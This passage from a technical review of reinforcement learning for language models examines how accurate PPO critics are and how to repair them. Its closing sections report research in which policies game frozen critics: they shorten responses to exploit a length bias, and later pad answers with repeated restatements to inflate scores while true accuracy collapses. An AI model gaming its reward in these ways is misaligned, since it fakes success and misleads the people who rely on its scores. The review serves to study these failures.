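With small batches, the critic saved more computation than it used. On the computer tasks, PPO at $\alpha = 0.5$ with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses, all three methods scored within 0.6 points of one another, and GRPO used 18–29% less computation. These runs used only one training seed per configuration, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

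In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also ran PPO at $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, its mean score was within 0.004 of the score with the lightest bootstrapping at every batch size, so any bias from light bootstrapping did little damage in these tasks. They did not repeat this test with language models. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low $\lambda$ for language models and used $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments.

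Direct measurements of the gradient support the explanation, though again only in control tasks. Wei and colleagues froze policies at various stages of training and estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories. The cosine model's typical error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, every version of PPO had lower alignment than GRPO from update 500 on, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, alignment fell further as training continued.

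In a last experiment, Wei and colleagues compared two critics at $\alpha = 1.5$. One was the critic from the main PPO runs, which could see information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution in mathematics. The other was an ordinary critic without that information. The two were almost equally good near the start of a response, but at the last token the better-informed critic explained 97% of the variation in reward and the ordinary one 53%. The policies trained with them differed by no more than 0.3 points in average accuracy on the five benchmarks. With light bootstrapping, then, a large improvement in the critic's late predictions made almost no difference to what the policy learned.

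## How accurate are critics in language-model training?

The published checks all show that critics learn to predict fairly well which problems a policy will solve, but barely learn which steps of a solution raise or lower its chance of success. The direct checks described here all use mathematics problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and policies of at most 8 billion parameters.

### Checking a critic against sampled endings

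A critic predicts an average, so one finished response can't show whether it was right. If the critic outputs 0.7 and the response fails, the prediction may still be perfect. Researchers therefore compare the prediction with a Monte Carlo value estimate, the average reward of many endings that the policy writes from the same point. When the reward is 0 or 1, the average over $K$ endings has a standard error of

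$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}},$$

which is largest when the value $V$ is 0.5.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues made the first of these measurements in *VinePPO* (2025) to find out why methods without a critic performed so well. Chen, Dong and colleagues turned the procedure into a State Value Estimation Benchmark in *Hista and Numca* (2026), freezing the policy and training only the critic. Three other papers checked critics from full PPO runs: *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026); *TPPO*, or Tracking-Value PPO (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026); and *PRIVY TO THE FOIL* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The Qwen models in the table are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

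| Study | Policy | States checked | Endings per state | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | DeepSeekMath 7B | – | 256 | 0.03 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | About 5,000 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 1,216 | 128 to 256 | 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 4,608 per checkpoint | 128 | 0.04 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3 | – | 256 | 0.03 |

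The check is expensive. Wang and colleagues sampled 5.9 million endings to examine two critics at five points in training. Most developers monitor explained variance instead, which needs no extra sampling:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the critic does no better than a constant. The critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score in this range, which would normally count as good, without using the response. If the policy solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a critic that outputs each problem's success rate at every token has an explained variance of 0.81.

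### Errors within a response

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the critic could distinguish good steps from bad ones. They had the policy write five possible next steps from the same point and checked how often the critic gave the highest-value step the highest score. For most of training, the critic did hardly better than the 20% expected from random choice. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the reference value started low and rose to 65%. Some of the misses were severe, with high scores for nearly hopeless positions and low scores for ones nearly certain to succeed.

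Chen and colleagues compared the critic with the average reward of 40 responses to the same problem, which is the kind of baseline GRPO uses. Although this average stays the same throughout a response, its mean absolute error was only slightly higher than the critic's on responses the critic had not seen (0.164 against 0.161). The critic's error fell to 0.152 after it had trained on the same responses. Sampling noise inflates all three figures, because with 20 endings per state even a perfect critic would show an error of up to 0.09. The noise is the same for every method, so the comparison is still fair. The critic's predictions also clustered close to the group average.

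The critic missed some of the information in the text of the responses. Chen and colleagues built a simple lookup table called Numca, which groups responses to the same problem by the numbers they have written so far and averages the rewards in each group. Its error was 0.136. On science questions, where numbers are less useful as milestones, it did no better than the group average.

Li and colleagues call the same fault value flattening. In their PPO run, the sampled values often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points of a solution while the critic's output hardly changed. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. They found a similar pattern in FrozenLake, a small maze game in which the true values are known. When they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings,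 the critic's map of values became smoother and less accurate.

A flat critic's predictions can also move in the wrong direction. In one response that Wang and colleagues examined, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then claimed that the only solution was $x = 0$. The chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across all the responses they sampled, the critic's changes had the same sign as the reference's 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

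These percentages somewhat understate the critic's accuracy. When the true value doesn't change between two points, the sampled values still differ slightly by chance, and no critic can predict the sign of that difference. In a separate comparison with a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than one standard error, and an ordinary critic was right 51.2% of the time. But about a third of purely random differences would also pass that filter. A correlation is less sensitive to this problem because it gives large changes more weight. Liang and colleagues found correlations near zero between the critic's changes and the sampled ones in two kinds of reasoning step that made up about 90% of their sample.

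Critics' errors tend to grow towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic has memorised how solutions to the training problems begin and generalises poorly to their more varied later steps. A critic whose predictions barely change during a response would show the same pattern even without memorisation. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the value starts near 0.5, so a constant prediction of 0.5 is accurate early on. By the last line, the outcome is nearly settled and the value is close to 0 or 1, so the same prediction is off by about 0.5. In the PPO runs of Liang and colleagues, the mean squared error at the last position they checked was about 0.15. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 if every outcome were settled by then.

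### One reward as the target for every token

The usual training target explains much of this. When the only reward comes at the end and the critic trains with lambda = 1, the target for every token is the response's final reward. If a policy makes a mistake, corrects it and gets the right answer, the critic's target is 1 at both the mistake and the correction.

In principle this is harmless, because the squared error at a given state is smallest when the critic outputs the average reward from that state, which is the value. But a training run rarely visits the same half-written solution twice, so the critic gets one outcome per state and must estimate the average from similar states. There are also far fewer outcomes than targets. Li and colleagues used batches of 512 responses with up to 8,192 tokens each, which gives up to about 4 million targets but only 512 separate outcomes.

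They trace the flattening to two effects of this arrangement. The first is visible in the loss itself. For a response of $T$ tokens with predictions $v_t$ and average prediction $\bar v$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within a response. For a successful response, a critic that predicts 0.5 in the first half and 0.9 in the second has a loss of 0.13, while one that predicts 0.7 throughout has a loss of 0.09.

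This penalty can't explain the flattening by itself, because the true values still give the lowest loss over many responses. Suppose every solution starts with a value of 0.5, and a decisive step halfway through moves it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The true values then have an average loss of 0.17, while a constant 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The critic can't predict 0.7 from the start, because the decisive step could still raise or lower the value. The penalty therefore matters mainly until the critic learns to recognise decisive steps, which may take much of the run with so few outcomes to learn from.

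The second effect is repetition. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and Li and colleagues found that they also move its parameters in almost the same direction. Thousands of nearly identical updates teach the critic that the whole response succeeded or failed, and obscure differences between its parts.

One proposed fix is to train the critic only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus 95% in long responses. The critic still makes a prediction at every token. Its error in tracking changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 39.3% and 47.9%, respectively.

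One of the paper's own tests is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Three random positions are as sparse as three fixed ones and usually lie hundreds of tokens apart in a long response, so they should also weaken both effects. Yet random positions scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, while fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% of the response scored 44.7%. Regular coverage of the whole response seems to matter more than sparseness. Removing the extra position near the end lowered the score to 44.1% and raised the repetition rate from 1.1% to 18.3%.

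Wang and colleagues kept the dense targets and changed the form of the critic. If the reward is 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success given the text so far, and each new token is a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \times \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

If the value is 0.5, a token that is four times as common in successful endings as in failed ones raises the odds of success from 1 to 4 and the value to 0.8. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so this critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. Each number has to represent how much the token changes the odds, whereas an ordinary critic makes a fresh prediction at each token.

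With the policy fixed and both critics trained with the same loss, the new form raised the share of correct signs from 50.7% to 52.7%, and from 51.1% to 53.9% for changes above one standard error. The policies improved much more, from 34.6% to 41.6% with 4 billion parameters and from 37.5% to 45.9% with 8 billion. The critic's advantage estimates may account for part of the difference, since in full training runs their signs matched the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did.

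The size of such gains also depends on the baseline PPO run. Li and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model on different problems, and their PPO without the repair scored 48.5% on mostly the same benchmarks, higher than the 45.9% Wang and colleagues reached with the repaired critic.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO drops the learned critic. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy samples nine endings, and their average reward becomes the value estimate. Everything else stays as in PPO, which makes this the cleanest test of how much PPO gains from better value estimates. VinePPO had the highest accuracy on both mathematics datasets and with both models tested. Each update took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO needed so many fewer updates that it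 matched PPO's best result in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller. The sampling takes more compute as responses get longer, and the responses in these experiments were short by current standards.

Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues all ran PPO with lambda = 1, using the critic only as a baseline, so its errors mostly added noise. The gains suggest that this noise had made the policies much worse, but they are not evidence that the policies had learned to pursue the critic's mistakes.

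### Showing the critic other attempts

A critic for mathematics has to judge whether a half-finished solution is likely to reach the correct answer, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Liang and colleagues make this easier by showing the critic two other responses to the same problem, normally one that succeeded and one that failed, each labelled with its outcome. PPO with groups of responses already generates these, and, like a reference solution, they leave the baseline unbiased.

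This critic was much more accurate. At the last position checked, its mean squared error was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary critic. It scored a partial response from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary critic. It also tracked changes within a response better, although the correlation with the sampled changes was still only about 0.2. The 4-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on five hard mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.5% to 50.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter policy's rose from 47.9% to 51.6%.

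The extra responses help the critic because they make the value of a half-written solution easier to work out. Liang and colleagues argue that they reduce uncertainty that the half-written solution leaves open. Strictly speaking they can't, because the policy finishes its response without seeing them, so the true value doesn't change. The explanation that the value becomes easier to work out also fits another of their results, in which critics with only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, when shown the extra responses, had a higher explained variance than ordinary critics as large as the policy.

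The contrast between success and failure was essential. When Liang and colleagues removed the labels, accuracy fell to 44.1% and 48.8%. When they showed the critic two attempts with the same outcome, accuracy was 43.6% and 48.6%. Showing it only the correct final answer gave 45.6% and 48.5%, not far above ordinary PPO. This may help explain why Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from showing the critic the reference solution.

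Venkatraman and colleagues had more success with reference answers. In all four of their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy, critics with hidden information led to higher rewards than ordinary critics. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where explained variance also rose most. The critic there saw the completed grid, so it could judge a move without solving the puzzle. In a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic saw the other responses in the group and their rewards. It did better than a group average, while the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the average. For future work, they suggest a generative critic, which would write out its reasoning before giving a value.

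### Starting the critic from a reward model

Yuan and colleagues studied a collapse in response length that began with a critic copied from a reward model. The reward model had been trained only on finished responses, so the critic scored unfinished text low. Such a critic's predictions rise steadily along every response, good or bad. Each one-step error $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$ is then positive on average, and generalised advantage estimation takes a weighted sum of these errors. At lambda = 0.95 the weights sum to about 20, so a critic whose output climbs by 0.001 per token adds roughly 0.02 to each advantage. When Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against position, they found the largest upward bias at the earliest tokens. They conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens over late ones, and so wrote shorter responses.

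Value pretraining trains the critic on the frozen starting policy's responses before reinforcement learning begins. With this fix, response length no longer collapsed, as this explanation predicts.

Pretraining has to do more than bring the critic's outputs into the right range. The loss dropped quickly at first and then slowly, and Yuan and colleagues think that during the slow phase the critic learns which tokens help. Early in reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with 50 steps of critic pretraining and 30.1% with 100 steps. With 150 steps, the score fell to 25.1%, possibly because the critic had begun to overfit.

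The full method, VC-PPO, combines value pretraining with separate lambdas for the critic and the policy. The rise from 5.6% to 49.0% reported earlier overstates its effect, because the higher score came from a run with twice the context length. At equal context length, PPO scored 5.6%, value pretraining with lambda = 1 for both networks scored 29.4%, and the full method scored 41.9%. GRPO scored 35.8%.

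Chen and colleagues' benchmark results support setting lambda = 1 for the critic's own targets. Their critic's error on new responses was 0.161 with lambda = 1 and 0.169 with lambda = 0.95. On responses it had trained on, the errors were 0.152 and 0.158. These small differences would hardly settle the choice alone, but they favor the same value as the argument that the reward fades over long responses.

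*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, builds on VC-PPO and sets the policy's lambda according to the length of each response, a rule that Wei and colleagues later used. A policy with 32 billion parameters scored 60 on the 2024 AIME with VAPO, compared with 5 with plain PPO and 50 with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. VAPO also changes the clipping, the weighting of long responses and the use of correct answers, so the critic accounts for only part of the gain.

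Later comparisons found little or no advantage for VAPO over PPO. Liang and colleagues measured 45.3% for VAPO and 43.5% for PPO with the smaller policy, and 47.6% and 47.9% with the larger one. Wang and colleagues measured 32.0% for VAPO and 34.6% for PPO with 4 billion parameters, and almost identical scores with 8 billion. The most likely reason is that the original comparison used a PPO run that had collapsed. Liang and colleagues gave their ordinary PPO the pretrained critic and lambda = 1 from the start, which removed the cause of the collapse.

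### How far to trust the critic

With predictions this poor, the cautious choice is to use the critic only as a baseline or to drop it. Some researchers instead want training to rely on critics more. *VAPO* argues that a good critic can credit individual steps, gives less noisy estimates than a single final reward, and applies what it learns from one response to similar ones. Methods that spread one score over a whole response lose these advantages, so fixing the critic should eventually lead to better policies than removing it.

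One experiment with lambda supports this view. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic, kept its own lambda at 1 and varied only the policy's. The policy scored 29.4% on the AIME at lambda = 1, 41.9% at 0.99, 41.3% at 0.95 and 34.3% at 0.9. At 0.99, the critic supplied nearly the whole training signal for much of a long response, yet the policy scored 12 points higher than at lambda = 1, where the signal is unbiased.

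Venkatraman and colleagues, who recommend avoiding low lambdas, found a similar effect at values very close to 1. They compared lambda = 1 with lambda = 0.999888, at which the first token of an 8,192-token response receives about 40% of the direct signal from the reward. The lower setting gave clearly higher rewards on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, both with an ordinary critic and with one given the answers, though they ran only two seeds per setting. Many earlier studies had compared lambda = 1 only with much lower values, such as 0.95, and could have missed a gain this close to 1.

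These results are compatible with the poor scores in the direct checks. A critic that can't rank neighbouring steps may still predict whether a solution is broadly going well, and relying on it removes a lot of noise from the updates. When noise is the larger problem, the policy benefits even though the critic's errors enter the average update. Larger batches reduce the noise, so the critic's errors matter relatively more, as the comparison by Wei and colleagues showed.

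Trust can also depend on how accurate the critic proves to be during training. Venkatraman and colleagues propose a baseline called TETHER that mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\,\hat V(s_t).$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, the algorithm calculates which weight would have predicted the rewards best and moves $\rho$ towards it. The change takes effect only from the next batch, which keeps the baseline unbiased.

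TETHER beat the critic alone on all four tasks. It also beat the group average on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on program prediction and did worse on Sudoku. Surprisingly, the weight on the critic rose highest on Sudoku, where the critic alone had performed worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic had held the policy back early in training, and that the policy never fully recovered after the critic improved.

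## What happens when a policy is trained directly against a critic?

A policy trained to raise a critic's output succeeds partly by finding cases where the critic's estimate is too high. If the critic is frozen, its predicted success rate can approach 100% while the policy's true success rate falls to zero. Refitting the critic on the policy's latest outcomes can prevent this collapse, and converting the critic's score to a pass or fail can limit the damage. Researchers have tested both remedies only on small models and narrow tasks.

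Most of the PPO runs in the last section used the critic as a baseline, where its errors mainly add noise. Here the policy is trained to maximize the critic's output, either by following the critic's gradient or by receiving the critic's score as its reward.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The problem is older than language models. Q-learning, a classic method, learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that will follow each action, and it prefers the action with the highest estimate. Its training target for an action is

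$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and the estimate for each is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but taking the maximum favours the action with the more positive error. At least one estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.55.

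Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If $n$ actions are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With errors of up to 0.1, the excess is 0.033 for two actions, 0.067 for five and 0.09 for twenty. It disappears when the best action's value is so far above the others that no error can change the order. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a larger excess in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

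Bootstrapping passes overestimates backwards, because an inflated value becomes part of the target for the state before it, where taking another maximum can inflate it further. According to one analysis, Q-learning should fail on a worst-case task with 60 steps, five actions and a final reward of 1 unless the errors stay below about 0.0094. In a simulated robot task from the same study, one network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no reward exceeded 1. One suggested remedy was to put more real reward into the targets, as a higher lambda does.

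Random rewards have the same effect as an imprecise network. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt simulated a roulette player who could walk away or choose among 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning's estimated value for every one-dollar bet was more than $22. The paper proposes Double Q-learning to fix this, which keeps two sets of estimates learned from separate experience. One set is used to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example with two equal actions, the second estimate averages 0.5, because its error is independent of the choice. When the actions differ in value, this method tends to underestimate, since the action chosen with the first set is sometimes a worse one.

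*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found the same bias in DQN, a deep network that learned to play Atari games. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimates began. A modified version, Double DQN, estimated values more accurately and scored much higher on several games. The paper also points out that overrating every action equally does no harm. This is also true of PPO's bootstrapping critic.

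Double DQN gets its second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network, so the two sets share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes Double DQN as only a partial fix.

### Taking the lower of two critics

A robot controller with continuous actions can't take a maximum over a list of options, so DDPG, described earlier, adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the critic's value estimate. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that this also leads to overestimates.

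Imagine two small updates to the same policy. One follows the critic's slope and produces $\pi_{\text{critic}}$, and the other follows the slope of the true value and produces $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Writing $\hat Q(\pi)$ for the critic's average estimate of a policy's actions and $Q(\pi)$ for their true average value, we get

$$\hat Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}).$$

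The first inequality holds because $\pi_{\text{critic}}$ came from the update that raises the critic's estimate fastest. The last holds because $\pi_{\text{true}}$ came from the update that raises the true value fastest. The middle one is the assumption that the critic doesn't underestimate the value of $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average. Together they show that the critic overestimates the value of the policy trained against it.

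Each update may overestimate value only slightly, but the error can build up. If the critic overrates a poor action, the policy takes that action more often, and the inflated value spreads to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG on two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the reward the policy then collected in 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were clearly too high.

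Double DQN's remedy barely helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and older networks were almost the same. Training two separate critics worked better. But the critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's predictions, so their errors weren't fully independent. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of the two in the training target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(\hat Q_1(s', \pi(s')),\; \hat Q_2(s', \pi(s'))\big).$$

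In the example with two equal actions, suppose the first critic chooses the action and the second makes independent errors of the same size. The first critic's estimate for the chosen action averages 0.55, the second's averages 0.50, and the minimum of the two estimates averages 0.475. The true value is 0.5, so the minimum is too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because a policy avoids underrated actions, so those errors don't spread through its choices. The minimum also tends to be higher for states where the estimates are less noisy, which favours those states. Their full algorithm, TD3, also updates the policy less often and averages the critic's targets over similar actions. It did better than existing methods on all seven control tasks they tried.

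The low bias also causes problems. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats it as an error to correct, and describes an earlier method that mixes the minimum of the two critics with their average. A second critic also can't help with errors that both critics share. If both overrate the same kind of action, the lower estimate is still too high.

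### Following the slope of a frozen critic

Tokens are discrete, so an ordinary language model has no gradient to follow between them. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses a continuous flow language model, which starts with random noise, refines one vector for each token position over a series of steps, and converts the vectors to tokens only at the end. The policy can therefore follow the gradient of a critic that reads the partly refined vectors.

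One experiment compared a frozen critic with a refitted one on Game24, a puzzle where the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once. The policy had 105 million parameters and refined each answer in 64 steps. A program checks the answers exactly, so the measured reward is the intended one, and any gap between the critic's predicted success and true success is critic error.

The critic was a copy of the policy network with a small output network, called the head, added on top. Han and colleagues trained it on 16,000 responses from the starting policy to predict success. It was accurate by the usual standards. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the outcomes, and among several attempts at the same puzzle, the one it scored highest was correct 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random pick.

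Each policy update takes one intermediate refinement step and changes the parameters to raise the critic's log-odds of success, $\ln\big(\hat V/(1-\hat V)\big)$. As in DDPG, the reward affects the policy only by training the critic. Log-odds help because the probability's gradient nearly vanishes when the critic is almost certain. With a refitted critic, training on the probability instead lowered the best accuracy by 4.0 points and the final accuracy by 6.1. However, log-odds have no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising them.

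When the policy was trained against the frozen critic, the critic's log-odds of success on the training puzzles rose from about 3 at iteration 250 to over 80 by iteration 1,500. Log-odds of 3 mean a 95% chance of success, and log-odds of 80 mean a chance of failure of about $2 \times 10^{-35}$. Over the same period, the true success rate on those puzzles fell from 78% to 0%. On puzzles outside the training set, accuracy rose from 44.0% to a best of 49.3%, then fell to 0.5% by the end.

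When Han and colleagues refitted the head after every policy update, accuracy peaked at 58.2% and finished at 57.5%. For each refit, the verifier scored fresh responses to 32 puzzles, and the head took two small training steps on stored outcomes. Every ten iterations, they tested whether the critic could still distinguish successes from failures among the newest 256 responses, and trained it further if it couldn't. The refitting was fairly crude, since the stored outcomes came from the last 512 iterations and so from many older versions of the policy. It was enough because a policy that moves towards overrated states soon produces failures there, and a refitted critic, unlike a frozen one, learns from those failures and lowers its predictions.

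PPO's critic already has this protection, because it trains on every new batch. Reward models and process reward models usually don't.

Han and colleagues gave the critic more training data and a better design before freezing it, but the policy still learned to exploit it within a few hundred updates. The table compares several versions of the critic on Game24.

| Critic | Correlation with outcomes before policy training | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
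|---|---|---|---|
| Full critic, head refitted | 0.93 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Full critic, whole network refitted | 0.93 | 49.7 | 49.3 |
| Full critic, frozen | 0.93 | 49.3 | 0.5 |
| Copied network not fine-tuned | 0.65 | 51.7 | 13.4 |
| One input missing | 0.53 | 47.0 | 12.9 |
| Random starting parameters | 0.43 | 37.9 | 4.1 |

Refitting alone doesn't seem to be enough either. The last three critics were poor predictors at the start, and their policies collapsed even though these critics were apparently refitted in the same way as the first. A critic may need to be both accurate at the start and kept up to date.

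An experiment with single updates helps explain why a frozen critic was useful at first. Han and colleagues moved the starting policy once along the critic's slope and measured its accuracy. On Game24, a step a quarter or half as long as the total distance covered in normal training raised accuracy by about 4 points. A full-length step lowered it by 1.2 points, which was within the margin of error. On Countdown, a similar puzzle with varying targets, the full-length step still raised accuracy by 3.9 points. Following the critic's slope worked well near the policy the critic had learned from and, at least on Game24, less well farther away.

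These steps used an optimiser that rescales each parameter's share of the update. Without the rescaling, a half-length step on Game24 reduced accuracy from 43% to zero. More than 90% of the raw gradient's squared length was in 1% of the parameters, and Han and colleagues think the step moved those parameters far outside the region where the critic had learned anything.

A critic's accuracy on a fixed policy can reveal little about how well a policy trained against it will perform. Han and colleagues compared a critic that made one prediction from the averaged features of all token positions with one that made a prediction at each position and averaged the predictions. On the same responses, the two were equally accurate and recommended similar updates. Yet in full training on Game24, the policy trained with the first critic reached 51.2% accuracy, while the policy trained with the second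 reached 58.2%. When the researchers swapped the critics at iteration 250, each policy ended up near the accuracy that the other critic had originally led to.

Refitting had limits on the other puzzles too. On Countdown, the single-prediction critic fell behind the changing policy, and accuracy began to decline. On Sudoku, accuracy declined under both designs even though the critics still separated successes from failures well. A critic can rank outcomes correctly without its slope pointing toward better outputs. The tasks were all puzzles with exact checkers, and the largest model had 652 million parameters. It is therefore unclear how well refitting would work for open-ended writing, where checking each new response is much harder.

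### A frozen critic as the only reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied value flattening, asked in *Unlocking the Critic* whether a critic could replace the verifier altogether. Their policy, an ordinary language model, writes responses, the critic scores each one at its last token, and PPO uses the score as the reward. The policy is not trained on gradients through the critic. The same critic provides the baseline, with lambda set to 1, so its errors affect the average update only through the reward.

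They began with ordinary PPO on mathematics problems, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a rule-based verifier. They took the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800, when the critic had learned from about 563,000 verified responses. Then they froze the critic and continued training the policy without the verifier.

The main test of the critic was its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The frozen critic scored 0.94 on responses from an early policy and 0.96 on responses from a late one. These scores are high partly because the critic detects which problems are easy. When only attempts at the same problem were compared, its average AUC was 0.84, far above the 0.58 from assuming that shorter responses are correct.

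These figures fit the earlier finding that critics' scores reflect the problem more than the steps taken to solve it. After only 256 tokens, the critic's overall AUC was 0.958, but its AUC among attempts at the same problem was 0.526, close to chance. The latter reached 0.84 only after 4,096 tokens, when most responses had finished.

The critic also had a length bias. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of this drop was justified, because accuracy fell from 92% to 14% over the same range. But the score also fell with length among correct responses, from 0.92 to 0.61, and among incorrect ones, from 0.37 to 0.17. For responses to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length had a correlation of −0.43.

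This bias does little harm when the critic only ranks responses, but a policy can easily exploit it by writing less. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score rose from 0.19 to 0.70 above the true success rate. Validation accuracy fell by 17 percentage points by step 100 and by 32 by step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic, and a longer length limit than the other runs. With the main policy and critic, the same reward shortened responses by 35% in 87 steps.

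### Correcting the score for length

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They sorted responses into ten groups by length. In each group, they measured how far the correct responses scored above or below the average for all correct responses, did the same for the incorrect ones, and subtracted the average of the two differences from every score in the group. For example, if short correct responses scored 0.05 above the average for correct responses and short incorrect ones scored 0.07 above the average for incorrect responses, they would subtract 0.06 from the score of every short response. Measuring correct and incorrect responses separately preserves the real difference in score between them.

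Four runs used the corrected score as a continuous reward, each with a different amount of correction. In the table, strength is how much the correction varies among eight responses to the same problem, as a percentage of the useful signal, which is the average score gap between correct and incorrect responses. Accuracy is measured on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME.

| Correction strength | Steps | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Change in response length |
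|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35.2% |
| 16% | 141 | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4.2% |
| 34% | 220 | 25.4 | 19.6 | +12.8% |
| 56% | 257 | 29.2 | 16.2 | +33.6% |

The starting policy scored 21.2%, and PPO with the verifier peaked at 25.0% and ended at 21.7%. Every run with the continuous score peaked and then declined, and three of the four finished below the starting policy. A fifth run, which replaced the critic's baseline with a group average, followed the same pattern.

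The benchmark is small, and each setting had only one run. The same starting policy scored between 20.0% and 24.2% when the runs began, so the first three peaks are hard to distinguish from luck. The 29.2% peak is more convincing because it was still 25.7% after Li and colleagues adjusted for picking the best of many noisy evaluations, compared with 21.4% to 22.7% for the later pass/fail runs. The critic's score seems to contain useful information that a pass/fail result lacks, but none of these runs kept a large gain.

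The length changes show how the correction replaced one exploit with another. With no correction, shorter responses scored higher, so the policy wrote less. The strongest of the four corrections subtracted up to 0.108 from the scores of short responses and added up to 0.129 to those of long ones. The total difference of 0.237 is almost as large as the average score gap between right and wrong answers to the same problem (0.256). A correction this large can match the critic's bias on average and still be too large for particular responses, and the policy can then raise its reward by lengthening those responses.

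In the run with the strongest correction, the policy lengthened its responses by stating its answer over and over. The average number of restatements per response rose from 1.8 at the start to 4.1 when accuracy peaked and 68 by step 250. The share of responses that never finished their reasoning grew from 25% to 91%. The wording varied, so a check for verbatim repetition found almost nothing.

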